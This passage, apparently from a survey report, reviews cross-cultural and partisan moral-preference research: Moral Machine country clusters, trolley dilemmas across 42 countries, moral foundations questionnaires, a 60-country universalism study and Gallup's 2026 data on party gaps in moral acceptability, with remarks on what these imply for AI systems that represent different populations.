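Personal characteristics mattered even less than nationality. The researchers had data on the age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views of 492,921 players. None of these six traits changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, which is five percentage points in the choices. When the researchers split players into two groups by each trait, both groups always favoured the same side. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, although women did so more strongly. The political left and right also favoured the same side on all nine preferences, but these preferences have little to do with the issues that parties fight over.

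### Three clusters of countries

The experiment's best-known result is a division of the world into three moral clusters. Awad and colleagues described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine AMCEs, then used an algorithm that starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence. The grouping is broadly consistent with the Inglehart–Welzel map. The grouping also reappeared when the researchers used only players who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain it.

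Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than players in the other two clusters. Players in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women, fit people and people of higher status, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The three clusters hardly differed in their preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, or people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

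These descriptions make the clusters sound further apart than they are, because the researchers standardized the AMCEs before comparing countries. For each factor, they measured how many standard deviations a country lay from the average country. If national AMCEs have a standard deviation of 0.02 on one factor, two countries that are two standard deviations apart differ by 0.04, or two percentage points in actual choices. If the standard deviation on another factor is 0.10, they differ by 0.20, or ten points. The algorithm treats these gaps as equal. Standardizing is reasonable for finding which countries resemble each other, since otherwise one or two factors could dominate the result. But it removes the information needed to tell how often people in different clusters would choose differently.

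Sampling error also adds to the differences between countries with few respondents. The smallest sample in the analysis was 101 people. If each played one session, they faced about 200 dilemmas designed to test age, and the standard error of the country's AMCE for age would be about 0.06. The true value could easily be 0.1 higher or lower than the estimate, and 0.1 is half the width of the scale on which the researchers plotted all the countries.

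However, countries that are culturally further from the United States also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine choices. The researchers used cultural distances that others had calculated from World Values Survey answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. Cultural distance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank by the difference between their choices and those of the United States. Guesses about how a country's people would play based on their answers about religion, family and politics would often be wrong.

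Some preferences also vary with national institutions. Players in richer countries with stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, players favored high-status characters more strongly. The preference for sparing women was stronger where women had better prospects of health and survival. Awad and colleagues don't claim to have identified the causes. But if institutions do shape these preferences, the preferences may change when the institutions change.

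### The players and the missing option

The players found the site themselves, often because someone had shared it, and were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They defend the results by pointing out that the differences between countries match known cultural groupings and economic statistics, and that adjusting for the make-up of the sample supported the results. They add that the players may resemble the first people to adopt self-driving cars.

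The match with other data is good evidence that the Moral Machine picked up real differences between countries, but it can't show that the percentages are right for whole populations. The players were probably more educated than other people in their countries, so the results may understate the gaps between those populations, as results from other educated samples do.

The game also doesn't let players say that age, or any other attribute, shouldn't matter, a problem that would remain even with a perfect sample. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can say so. They asked 2,352 adults, in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, how designers should program self-driving cars. About half had to choose between, say, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The rest could also choose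 to treat the lives of men and women equally.

Participants who had to choose whom the car would save gave much the same answers as Moral Machine players, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted it to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to all eight questions except whether to save more people or fewer.

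In another study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered people's age, gender and status. Almost 90% chose the first car. Bigman and Gray compare the Moral Machine to an imaginary version that makes people choose between black and white victims. They argue that those choices might reveal a racial bias but would not show that the players want racist cars.

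In *Reply to*, published alongside the critique, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the questions. The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, though it could be described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection and run a version with 843 Americans in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status. But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and on lawfulness a small majority, 53.1%, now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

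The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data. After a session, players could set a slider for each of the nine factors to show how much it should count. The age slider ran from saving the young to saving the old, with equal treatment in the middle. The table compares the results of the other two methods with the answers of 585,531 players who moved at least one slider.

| Factor | Moral Machine dilemmas | Most common slider setting | Bigman and Gray, with equal treatment as an option |
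|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Strong preference for humans | Favours humans | Not asked |
| More lives or fewer | Strong preference for more | Favours more | Most common answer is to save more |
| Young or old | Strong preference for the young | Favours the young | About 80% for equal treatment |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Preference for legal | Favours legal | Depends on the wording |
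| High or low status | Preference for high status | Equal | 84.7% for equal treatment (reworded version) |
| Women or men | Weak preference for women | Equal | 92.6% for equal treatment (reworded version) |
| Fit or unfit | Weak preference for the fit | Equal | 88.8% for equal treatment (reworded version) |

People want to save more lives, whichever method is used to ask them. When they can say that a factor shouldn't count, most say so about status, gender and fitness, and it would be a mistake to build preferences about these factors into a car based on people's choices in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues accept this for status, where players' slider settings contradicted their choices.

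People's views on age are harder to determine. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices, and players may have left them near those positions or wanted to appear consistent. The researchers found the same pattern among players who had moved the age slider, but those players had also just spent a session choosing between young and old. Bigman and Gray's wording may have pushed people toward equal treatment instead. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features, including age.

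The missing option matters for comparisons between countries too. Suppose people in one country want cars to ignore age, while people in another want cars to save children. If they have to choose whom to save, most people in both countries may save the child, and the Moral Machine would record only a difference of degree. AI systems that served the two populations faithfully would still act differently. Bigman and Gray surveyed only the United States and Britain, so their results can't show how often this happens.

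### Trolley problems around the world

In the trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. The Moral Machine site offered three versions of it in a separate "Classic" mode. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

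In the Switch version, a man can divert a vehicle heading for five people to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the vehicle saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the vehicle's path. On average across countries, 81% of players would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

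Countries can rank the dilemmas in the same order and still have opposing majorities on one of them. In Switch, average support for diverting the trolley is far enough above 50% that most countries should have a majority in favour. In Footbridge, average support for pushing is almost exactly 50%, and Awad and colleagues found large differences between countries, so the majority must favour pushing in some countries and oppose it in others. Two AI systems could both rank pushing as worse than diverting and still give opposite advice about whether to push.

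Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than Chinese or Japanese players. But Americans are among the most willing in the West, while the Chinese and Japanese are among the least willing in Asia, so the common comparison between the United States and China exaggerates the difference between East and West. Small samples can also mislead. One earlier study found that Russians were less willing than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger one found no gap between Russians and Americans.

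Awad and colleagues think part of the variation depends on relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. In 23 countries with data, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. They reason that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person for five, at least in the Western countries where psychologists have studied this, and that losing a friend's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace. This fits the data, but most of the correlation comes from a handful of Asian countries. If people are only hiding their willingness to sacrifice, an AI system meant to represent their views faithfully will misrepresent them by following their stated answers. The researchers suggest that social pressure may even make the idea unthinkable, in which case the answers are sincere.

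The sample was again far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 players who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They were also fairly secular and leaned left. This may partly explain why so many were willing to push someone off a bridge.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, investigated why people object more to some sacrifices than to others. A 2009 American experiment had pointed to two features of the Footbridge case: the victim's death is the means of saving the five, not a side effect (intention), and the killer has to use their own strength (personal force). Bago and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries, whom they grouped into the three Moral Machine clusters. Each participant read one trolley dilemma and rated the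 sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Some, for instance, read about killing the man on the bridge by throwing a switch, and others about pushing him with a pole.

The table shows how much each feature lowered the ratings, in standard deviations. The last column gives the Bayes factor for the 2009 finding that the two features together lower approval by more than the sum of their separate effects. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if this interaction exists than if it does not. The team required a factor above 10.

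| Cluster | Effect of personal force (*d*) | Effect of intention (*d*) | Participants in the interaction test | Bayes factor for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.41 | 323 | 0.6 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.64 | 690 | 9.4 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.70 | 2,971 | More than 100 billion |

In all three clusters (East, South and West), people found the sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force or when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. The evidence that these two factors interact was conclusive only in the West. The team had calculated that it needed 1,800 participants per cluster and had far fewer in the East and South, so this result doesn't show that people there reason differently.

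The samples were small because the team excluded 81% of participants from the main analysis. More than half of all participants already knew dilemmas of this kind, and others failed attention checks or found the material confusing. Confusion was more common in the Eastern cluster (19%) than in the Western one (9%). When Bago and colleagues included people who knew the dilemmas, the evidence for the interaction became strong in the South. When they excluded nobody, it became strong in the East as well. With a second set of dilemmas, about a speedboat and drowning swimmers, the evidence remained inconclusive in both clusters. Including everyone also reduced the effect of intention in the East from 0.41 to 0.17, so the direction of that effect is much better established than its size.

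The team had expected both features to matter more in collectivistic countries, but their planned tests found no strong evidence of this.

Awad and colleagues attribute the universal order of the three trolley problems to basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a later paper that reviews this research, points out that they offer no evidence for this explanation. A rule that every society teaches its children could produce the same order.

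Both large studies reached people with internet access, most of them young and educated, and neither covered small-scale societies. *Small-scale utilitarianism* adds a little evidence from a horticultural population in Nicaragua, where people also showed high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several. This willingness is therefore not confined to students and internet users.

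## Which moral concerns people weigh, in moral foundations research and studies of universalism

Moral foundations theory is psychologists' best-known attempt to map the concerns behind people's moral choices, which surveys of verdicts and dilemmas do little to explain. In 2004, Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed research in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and proposed that societies everywhere build their moralities on the same few kinds of intuition, or "foundations". *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, illustrates the idea with Brahmins in India who considered it immoral for a son to have a haircut or eat meat within ten days of his father's death. According to the theory, this rule is a local version of a concern with purity found in other societies too, although most Westerners would see nothing wrong with the haircut.

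### The questionnaires

In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek used five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers often call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together.

The standard questionnaire, published in 2011, has 30 questions in two halves. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second, they say whether they agree with moral statements, such as that disgusting acts are wrong even if they hurt nobody. The first half fits the theory awkwardly, because if moral judgments come from quick intuitions, people may not know which considerations affect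 theirs.

The fairness questions also mixed the idea that everyone should get the same with the idea that people who contribute more should get more. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality, and dropped the questions about relevance. They began with 116 statements and cut them to 36 over several rounds of surveys. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The three studies covered 25 populations.

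| Foundation | What it concerns | Example statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | It hurts me to see a person's needs ignored |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | The world would improve if all incomes were the same |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | Harder workers deserve to end up richer |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | People should defend their country when it needs them |
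| Authority | Respect for legitimate authority and tradition | Obeying one's parents is a virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Staying a virgin until marriage is admirable |

Equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated. The correlation averaged 0.21 across 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In Belgium, knowing a person's views on equal incomes therefore barely helps predict whether that person also wants to reward hard work.

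### How much the foundations vary between countries

Atari and colleagues gave the statements to about 205 adults in each of those 19 countries, using quotas for age, gender and political orientation. The between-country shares in the table are calculated from the averages and standard deviations they published, with every country counted equally.

| Foundation | Lowest country average | Highest country average | Between-country share of variance | Same share without Japan |
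|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) | 14% | 7% |
| Equality | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) | 10% | 7% |
| Proportionality | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) | 14% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) | 18% | 12% |
| Authority | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) | 17% | 8% |
| Purity | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) | 30% | 29% |

Japan has the lowest average on every foundation except purity, and Egypt has the highest on every foundation except authority. A difference in how the two populations use the scale is a likelier explanation than Egyptians caring more about almost everything, including both equal pay and unequal pay. The between-country shares for care and authority are fragile, because leaving out one of these countries roughly halves them.

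Purity is the exception, since its share hardly changes without Japan. Its share is also close to the 31% that Palikot and colleagues found for questions about sexuality in the World Values Survey, which is unsurprising because the two statements that measure purity best are about chastity and virginity. Egypt and Ireland are about 2.1 standard deviations apart on purity but only 0.5 apart on care. The purity gap is approximate, because Atari and colleagues found that several purity statements worked differently across countries, and they advise caution in comparing the averages.

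Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Many of the Muslims came from Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so what looks like a religious difference could be a national one. The three groups' averages on care were much closer (4.18, 4.03 and 3.72).

The foundations also cluster differently across countries. In the United States, care and equality form one cluster and the other four form a second, which roughly matches the old division into individualizing and binding concerns. Atari and colleagues found two clusters in only three of the 19 countries. In Ireland and New Zealand they resembled the American ones, but in Peru equality clustered with purity. In the other 16 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. This may again partly reflect a habit of agreeing with every statement, but it is a reason not to assume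 that someone in Cairo who cares a lot about the poor will care less about tradition.

### The link with politics

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's best-known claim was that liberals put care and fairness well above the other three moral concerns, while conservatives weigh all five about equally. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Moral foundations and political orientation* by pooling 605 effect sizes from 89 samples. These covered 33,804 people, in addition to 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, a website that the theory's founders had relied on heavily.

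Young (2021) found in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* that the basic pattern held, but the effects were about twice as large among the website's visitors as in the other samples. People who seek out a morality quiz are probably more interested in politics than most, and perhaps more extreme.

More than half of the 89 samples in the earlier meta-analysis came from the United States, so Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, pooled 46 studies from elsewhere, with 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. His correlations, shown in the table, were quite similar to the earlier ones. A positive number means that people further to the right scored higher.

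| Foundation | Correlation with conservative or right-wing identity | Standardized gap (*d*) | Overlap | Likely range of correlations across samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 0.3 | 88% | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 0.5 | 80% | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 0.6 | 77% | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.8 | 67% | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.36 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.06 to 0.61 |

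The gap is again between people one standard deviation to the left of centre and people one standard deviation to the right. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person on the right has the higher authority score about 72% of the time. The person on the left has the higher care score only 59% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

The last column gives the estimated range of about 95% of the true correlations, based on how much Castilla-Estévez found they vary between samples. The ranges are so wide that in some samples the right probably cares slightly more than the left about preventing harm, and in others authority scores barely differ between left and right.

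The old fairness score also combined equality and proportionality, two concerns that divide left and right. In the 19-country study, people on the left scored higher on equality and lower on proportionality than people on the right. With the other foundations held constant, each extra point on equality went with a position 0.57 points further left on a ten-point political scale, and each extra point on authority went with a position 0.55 points further right. Equality scores also tended to be higher at both political extremes than in the middle, a pattern that can't be seen from a single correlation.

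Researchers can also compare a person's concerns with each other instead of with other people's. PsyPost describes an analysis that subtracted each respondent's average across all foundations from their score on each one, which removes any general tendency to agree. After this adjustment, liberals clearly favoured care and fairness, while conservatives favoured loyalty, authority and purity. Kivikangas nonetheless writes, in a summary for the psychologists' society SPSP, that almost all political groups agree that morality is above all about not harming others.

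### Where the political pattern weakens

The link is weaker among people who don't follow politics. In the SPSP summary, Kivikangas writes that among Black and Hispanic Americans with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives showed no moral difference. Among Black Americans in general, conservatism was only very weakly associated with authority and purity. Young adds that conservative women cared about harm about as much as liberal women, so the gap on care came from conservative men.

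The political labels a survey uses can also affect its results. Kivikangas, Lönnqvist and Ravaja asked a representative sample of Finns to place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale and a left-right scale. Conservatives scored higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, but the two groups barely differed on care or fairness. People on the left and right differed on every foundation except purity. In Latvia and some other formerly communist countries, people associate conservatism more with the left. However, Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two kinds of label across his samples, so the Finnish result may not apply widely.

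He found stronger correlations in more individualistic countries and weaker ones in more traditional countries. He explains this by suggesting that individualistic societies contain a wider variety of moral outlooks. But none of the cultural measures he tried helped explain the results for care or loyalty. Another possible explanation is that left and right mean less to people in countries where parties form around religion, ethnicity or a particular leader.

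Using the standard 30-question questionnaire instead of another one raised the correlation by about 0.12 for loyalty and 0.20 for purity, in a statistical model that also accounted for other features of the samples. These increases are large compared with the average correlations of 0.28 and 0.36, so part of the measured gap between left and right depends on how researchers word the questions.

### Rival explanations

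Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein doubt that there are several separate foundations. In their theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act when they see someone intentionally hurting a vulnerable victim, and they condemn it more strongly the more harm they see. On this view, liberals and conservatives disagree because they see different victims. A conservative who objects to pornography would be thinking of harm to marriages, children or souls, so a separate concern with purity would not be needed to explain the objection.

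Haidt's most famous counterexample to the harm theory is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, secretly and with contraception. Many people still call this wrong after they have run out of reasons. Supporters of the harm theory answer that readers may not believe the story's assurance that nobody gets hurt. Defenders of moral foundations theory reply that if "harm" includes damage to the soul or the social order, almost any objection can count as a perception of harm, which makes the harm theory very hard to test.

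The revised questionnaire offers weak evidence against Gray and Schein's theory that all moral concern centres on perceived harm. If the theory were right, one might expect care to be the foundation most closely connected to the others. Atari and colleagues found that authority had that position in 14 of the 19 countries, and care in none. The evidence is weak because the care statements measure compassion for people who suffer, rather than whether respondents think that, say, premarital sex hurts anyone.

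Researchers on both sides of the dispute accept that conservatives condemn some acts that liberals allow, so resolving it would mainly help show whether evidence about who gets hurt could bring the two groups' moral judgments closer together.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, accept that moral foundations are associated with politics, but their evidence consistently favoured ideology as the predictor of moral scores. They used two surveys that questioned the same people more than once and a third, nationally representative one. Moral foundations theorists usually treat moral intuitions as a cause of political views, which implies that a person's moral scores should predict their later politics. The results fit better with the explanation that people first side with a party and then learn to value what its supporters value.

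The original questionnaire measured some foundations poorly. When Atari and colleagues gave it to Americans and Indians, the internal consistency of the answers was 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness, below the usual minimum of 0.70. Random error makes a measure worse at predicting anything, so it is not quite fair to compare the predictive power of these foundations with that of a more stable measure such as ideology. This is less of a problem for loyalty, authority and purity, which all scored at least 0.78.

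Other political psychologists trace conservatives' higher scores on these three foundations to authoritarianism, a readiness to submit to leaders and punish people who break the group's rules. This explanation, like Hatemi and colleagues' findings, suggests that the scores partly measure political outlook. If so, they would add little for an AI system that already had data on a user's politics.

### Moral universalism

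People describe themselves in moral foundations questionnaires, whereas economists have studied a narrower concern, moral universalism, by asking people to divide money. Universalism means giving strangers the same moral weight as members of one's own group. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured it in nationally representative samples totaling about 64,000 people in 60 countries. The survey was part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll, and nearly all interviews took place by telephone.

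Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to divide it all between two other people with the same standard of living. In two of the questions, one recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's country and the other was a relative, friend, neighbour, fellow believer or member of the same ethnic group. In a third question, the recipients were a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world. Since respondents couldn't keep any of the money, their answers don't depend on how generous they are.

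The answers have a simple interpretation if each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. Let α<sub>G</sub> be the weight that a respondent gives to the group member and α<sub>S</sub> the weight given to the stranger. With logarithmic utility, a standard way to express diminishing returns, the best share for the group member is

α<sub>G</sub> / (α<sub>G</sub> + α<sub>S</sub>)

On average, respondents gave about 63% of the money to the closer person, which implies that they weighted that person's welfare about 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger's. The study's universalism score is the percentage given to the more distant person, averaged over the domestic and foreign questions. A person who always splits the money equally scores 50, and one who gives everything to the closer person scores 0.

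This measure captures moral views as well as preferences. Cappelen and colleagues asked a random half of respondents what they thought was morally right instead of what they would do, and the average share for the closer person differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two halves. So most people who favour their own group seem to think it is morally right to do so.

The choices are hypothetical, but they are somewhat related to behaviour. People who scored 50 were 6 percentage points more likely than those who scored 0 to report having helped a stranger in the past month. In an earlier American study, answers to similar questions also correlated strongly with choices about real money.

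Some answers looked like mistakes. In 11% of decisions, respondents gave less to the closer person, and those who gave the most to strangers in the survey were the least likely to have helped one. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers had been entered in reverse by mistake, and switched about half of them. Nearly all their results were similar when they used the raw data.

### Universalism within and between countries

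People within the same country differ widely. About 27% of all respondents split the money equally throughout, 6% gave everything to the closer person, and 60% fell in between. The remaining 7% gave slightly more to strangers.

Average universalism scores range from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Nationality accounts for 8.4% of the variation between individuals, which means two countries' averages typically differ by about 0.43 standard deviations. Countries differ less on universalism than on most of the moral judgments about sex and family in the World Values Survey.

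In every country, the average respondent favours the closer person, but by different amounts. These differences would affect how an AI system divided the $1,000. If it followed the average Ethiopian respondent, it would give the more distant person about $460, whereas if it followed the average Chinese respondent, it would give about $260. If it had to choose a single recipient, it would choose the closer person in both cases.

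People in different countries also largely agree about who counts as close. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured relatives more than any other group, and in 42, friends came second. People favoured members of their own religion or ethnic group much less. Western Europeans were especially even-handed between compatriots and foreigners, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed when both recipients were compatriots.

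Universalism had a slightly negative correlation with national income (−0.24), which contradicts a popular theory among cultural psychologists that rich Western societies are unusually impartial. Graduates were more universalist than their compatriots in rich Western countries, but less so in low- and middle-income countries. White and Muthukrishna found that more educated people hold more Western values almost everywhere, so universalism may be one part of the Western outlook that doesn't come with education.

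Gender and age had more consistent effects. Men gave about 2 percentage points less to the distant person than women did. Giving also fell with age, so an 80-year-old would give about 5 points less than a 20-year-old.

Cappelen and colleagues think that historical ways of making a living may explain some of the national differences. Universalism was lower in countries where extended families were traditionally tight-knit and where farmers relied on irrigation, both of which reward cooperation with people nearby. People who had lived longer under democracy were more universalist, even compared with others in the same country, but this result was not statistically significant in the raw data.

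### Universalism, policy views and voting

Universalists tend to hold views that people in rich countries usually associate with the left. Across the whole sample, they were more supportive of reducing inequality, helping the poor abroad, protecting the global environment and admitting immigrants, and less supportive of a strong military. But they were not significantly more positive about immigrants in their own neighbourhood.

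The type of universalism matters for some issues. Support for reducing inequality at home rose with even-handedness among compatriots but not with even-handedness towards foreigners. Even-handedness towards foreigners better predicted support for helping the poor abroad, though the effect was modest. Someone who split the money equally between a compatriot and a foreigner was about 0.17 points more supportive, on a four-point scale, than someone who gave the foreigner nothing.

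In *Moral Values and Voting*, Enke (2020) used the moral foundations questionnaire to compare the weight Americans gave to care and fairness with the weight they gave to loyalty and authority, and measured the same balance in politicians' language. Presidential candidates tended to do better among voters whose moral values matched the candidates' rhetoric. Americans' values had also shifted towards loyalty and authority over the previous decade, especially in rural areas.

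Applying these results to other electorates would be risky. The links between universalism and policy views were twice as strong in rich Western countries as in rich countries elsewhere, such as Japan and South Korea. In low- and middle-income countries, universalism explained very little of the variation in political views. In India, for example, a person's willingness to share with strangers is therefore a poor predictor of their political views, and probably of their vote.

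## Comparing political parties issue by issue

People on the left and right differ only moderately in how much weight they give to concerns such as care and authority, but their judgments of particular acts can differ much more. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans for such judgments every May since 2001. For Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,001 adults and asked whether they considered each of 20 acts morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they thought it should be legal.

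### Where Democrats and Republicans disagree

The table shows the percentage of each party's supporters who called an act morally acceptable. The figures come from Gallup's tables and two news reports on the poll, the Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets* and Arnold's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026*. These sources give no party percentages for four of the acts, so the table places those acts using the descriptions in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* and the previous year's results in Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025).

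| Position of the parties | Act | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides | Abortion | 73% | 18% | 55 |
| | Changing one's gender | 60% | 5% | 55 |
| | Gay or lesbian relations | 81% | 35% | 46 |
| | The death penalty | 33% | 76% | 43 |
| | Sex between teenagers | 54% | 16% | 38 |
| At least one party close to an even split | Having a baby outside marriage | 76% | 44% | 32 |
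| | Research on embryonic stem cells | 75% | 48% | 27 |
| | Wearing animal fur | 47% | 70% | 23 |
| | Medical testing on animals | 43% | 51% | 8 |
| | Doctor-assisted suicide | – | – | 24 to 38 |
| | Sex between an unmarried man and woman | – | – | 24 to 38 |
| Same side, unequal strength | Pornography (most in both parties reject it) | – | – | 24 to 38 |
| | Suicide | 32% | 8% | 24 |
| | Birth control | 92% | 79% | 13 |
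| | Gambling | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| | Polygamy | 17% | 7% | 10 |
| | Divorce (most in both parties accept it) | – | – | – |
| No clear difference | Married people having an affair | 8% | 3% | 5 |
| | Cloning humans | 7% | 4% | 3 |
| | Cloning animals | 27% | 25% | 2 |

The Miami Herald reports the 32% and 8% as figures for doctor-assisted suicide. They are almost certainly the figures for suicide, because 49% of all adults accept doctor-assisted suicide and only 21% accept suicide.

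If two AI systems each followed the majority of a different party, they would contradict each other on the first five acts and agree on the last nine. The poll is too small to show whether they would agree on the six in between. Gallup asked about 750 people about each act, of whom perhaps 200 to 250 supported each party. The margin of error is about 9 or 10 points for one party's percentage and about 12 to 14 for a gap between parties. Having a baby outside marriage shows how easily an act can change category, since majorities of both parties accepted it in 2025.

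The classification also depends on the answers a survey offers. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports on two Pew surveys that let people say an act is "not a moral issue". With that option available, 65% of Republicans but only 39% of Democrats call viewing pornography wrong, so the parties are on opposite sides. Another 41% of Democrats say it is not a moral issue, and only 20% call it acceptable. Gallup's poll doesn't offer the third answer, and many Democrats who would choose it apparently answer "wrong" instead.

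People's moral judgments don't always match the policies they support, either. Only a third of Democrats in Gallup's poll call the death penalty morally acceptable, but in a July 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 51% of Democrats and independents who lean Democratic favoured it and 48% opposed it. Gallup found that 74% of Republicans call abortion morally wrong, but only 26% want it to be illegal in all circumstances, and two-thirds would allow it in some. An AI system serving Republicans should therefore not assume that they would want it to treat every abortion alike.

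Views also differ by age within each party. Among Democrats and those who lean towards the party, 58% of people aged 65 and over call viewing pornography wrong, compared with 32% of those under 30. Evans and Corichi found this age gap to be as wide as the gap between the parties, and the oldest Democrats side with Republicans on this issue. Young Republicans are closer to their elders on homosexuality, which 54% of them call wrong, compared with 14% of young Democrats.

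### How the gaps have moved since 2001

In 2025, Gallup reviewed 25 years of its poll and found that the gap between the parties had widened on 12 of these 20 acts, stayed about the same on six, and narrowed on two (medical testing on animals and cloning humans). Many of the changes were slight, and some appeared only in the latest year.

Riffkin (2014), in *New Record Highs in Moral Acceptability*, found that Democrats became more accepting of ten acts over the first decade or so, while Republicans changed little. Between 2003 and 2014, the share of Democrats who accepted having a baby outside marriage rose from 52% to 72%, while the Republican share was 40% in both years. The gap therefore grew from 12 points to 32, and it is still 32 points.

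Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* (2023) nevertheless describes the gap on this act as fairly constant. It includes independents who lean towards a party, and it compares 2003, 2013 and 2023. Republican acceptance was 50% in 2013, ten points higher than a year later. With samples this small, the choice of years can determine whether a trend appears.

Republicans became more accepting of gay and lesbian relations, then less accepting. WORLD's *Report shows record partisan divide over same-sex marriage* (2025) puts Republican acceptance at about 56% in 2022 and 38% in 2025, and it was 35% in Gallup's 2026 poll. Democratic acceptance nearly doubled between 2001 and 2025, to 86%, then fell to 81%. Two AI systems that each followed one party's majority would both have called gay relationships acceptable in 2022, but would disagree in 2026.

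Abortion has divided the parties for longer. Deseret News (2025) reports that 42% of Republicans called themselves pro-choice in 1995. In 2026 the figure was 17%, compared with 81% of Democrats. Democrats' support for legal abortion in any circumstances rose sharply after the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. ABC News' *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (2026) reports that the divide over whether abortion should be legal is the widest in nearly 20 years of Pew surveys.

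Other gaps have different histories. The parties held similar views on doctor-assisted suicide in 2003 and 2013, and Gallup found a significant gap only in 2023. The gap on the death penalty has hardly changed in two decades. Gallup has asked about changing one's gender only since 2021. The gap on that question fell from 62 points in 2025 to 55 in 2026, mainly because Democrats became less accepting, but a change of that size could easily be sampling error.

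### Party gaps beside country gaps

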